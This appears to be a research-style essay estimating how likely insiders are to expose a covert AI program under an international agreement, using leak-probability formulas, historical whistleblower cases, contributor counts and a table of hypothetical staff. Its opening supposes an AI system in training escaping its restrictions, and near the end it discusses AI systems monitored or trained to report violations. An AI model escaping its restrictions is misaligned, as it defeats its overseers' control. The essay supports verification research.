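A shared alarm could have the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 insiders each have a p of one in 100,000, which gives a 3 percent chance of at least one disclosure over three years. Then the system they are training escapes its restrictions and the whole staff hears about it. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it that week, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent. If only 40 people heard, the chance would be 4 percent, so managers would have good reason to keep such news within the team concerned.

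One disclosure may also change the odds of the next. A colleague's arrest could frighten the others into silence, while a colleague's safe arrival abroad could encourage them.

The formula also assumes that p is the same every year. The insiders who exposed weapons programs had worked on weapons for years before they told any outsider. A covert AI program might need only two or three years to finish its work, and if people take a long time to change their minds, p would be lowest in those years. The historical rates, which average over long careers, would then be too high for such a program.

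### Reports that change nothing

Grimes assumed that any leak would end the secret. Hagen's best counterexample is Grimes's own case of NSA surveillance. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, also revealed relevant information before Snowden did. The press and Congress paid some attention, but the surveillance continued and most people did not regard it as an established fact. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof.

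Similarly, a group of Black professionals, including a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial denouncing the Tuskegee study to The New York Times and The Washington Post, and nothing came of it. Peter Buxtun finally exposed the study in 1972, after several earlier attempts.

These cases suggest separating two chances: p, that an insider discloses in a given year, and q, that a disclosure reaches somebody who believes it and acts. With N insiders over T years, the chance that the program is exposed is 1 − (1 − pq)^(NT). For 1,000 insiders, three years and a p of one in a thousand, that chance is 95 percent if every disclosure is believed and acted on, but 45 percent if q is one in five. The earlier leaks also mean that insiders talked sooner and more often than Grimes allowed, so his method probably understates p and overstates q.

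A treaty verifier might do better than a newspaper, because its job would be to check such reports and it could compare them. A second insider who names the same warehouse makes the first much easier to believe, unless the two have talked to each other. If the verifier acted only on two independent reports, though, p would have to be higher to give the same chance of action. With a p of one in a thousand, the chance of at least two reports is 80 percent, but with one in ten thousand it is only 4 percent.

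### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for three AI models. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each person had a one in ten thousand chance of disclosing each year, the chance of at least one disclosure over three years would be 8, 15 and 31 percent for teams of these sizes.

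These lists date from 2023 and 2024 and show how companies worked then. The companies also defined contributors differently from one another, and OpenAI left out the Microsoft staff who helped with its computing infrastructure. A covert team might be smaller, because it could copy published methods and would have no product to sell. Its pool of potential recruits is larger. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to matter to frontier AI research.

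None of the three lists includes the people who build, maintain or supply data centers. Hiding a site can increase the number of such people. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. The state might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one before, and that company's staff would then be possible informants.

The next table describes an invented program with a new hidden data center. All the numbers are assumptions. The expected number of disclosures from each group is the number of people times years times p.

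| Staff | People | Years | Assumed yearly p | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 300 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Officials, security and finance staff | 100 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 |
| Construction workers | 1,500 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.015 |
| Maintenance staff and suppliers | 200 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.006 |

The total is 0.95 expected disclosures, which gives a 61 percent chance of at least one. The researchers account for nearly all the risk. Construction workers are more than two-thirds of the people but add almost nothing to it, because under the table's assumptions few of them would know what they were building.

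### Fewer people as AI does more

The leading AI companies are also trying to automate those researchers' work. Scher writes that humans remain important in the process, but he expects that to change substantially within the next several years.

A company that automates research may keep all its staff and do more research. A covert program has a reason to cut staff instead, since each person it does without is one fewer who could talk. If the hypothetical program needed only 30 researchers instead of 300, the chance of a disclosure would fall from 61 to 13 percent. The state would get the same result by keeping all 300 and screening them well enough to cut their p by 90 percent. If it did both, the chance would be about 6 percent.

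The people who remained might not be typical insiders. Someone who supervises a large team of AI systems would understand more of the program than a researcher who worked on one part of it, and could give a verifier a fuller account. But a state that needed only 30 people could choose them much more carefully.

Site workers would then matter more to a verifier. If the verifier publicized what a hidden data center looks like and how to report one, and this raised each construction worker's p to one in ten thousand, the chance of a disclosure from the program with 30 researchers would rise from 13 to 24 percent. The publicity would not help if the state used a data center it had finished before the agreement began.

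AI systems might also report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A cheating state could remove or skip this training, but whoever did so or ordered it would then know about the violation. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. He also warns that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.
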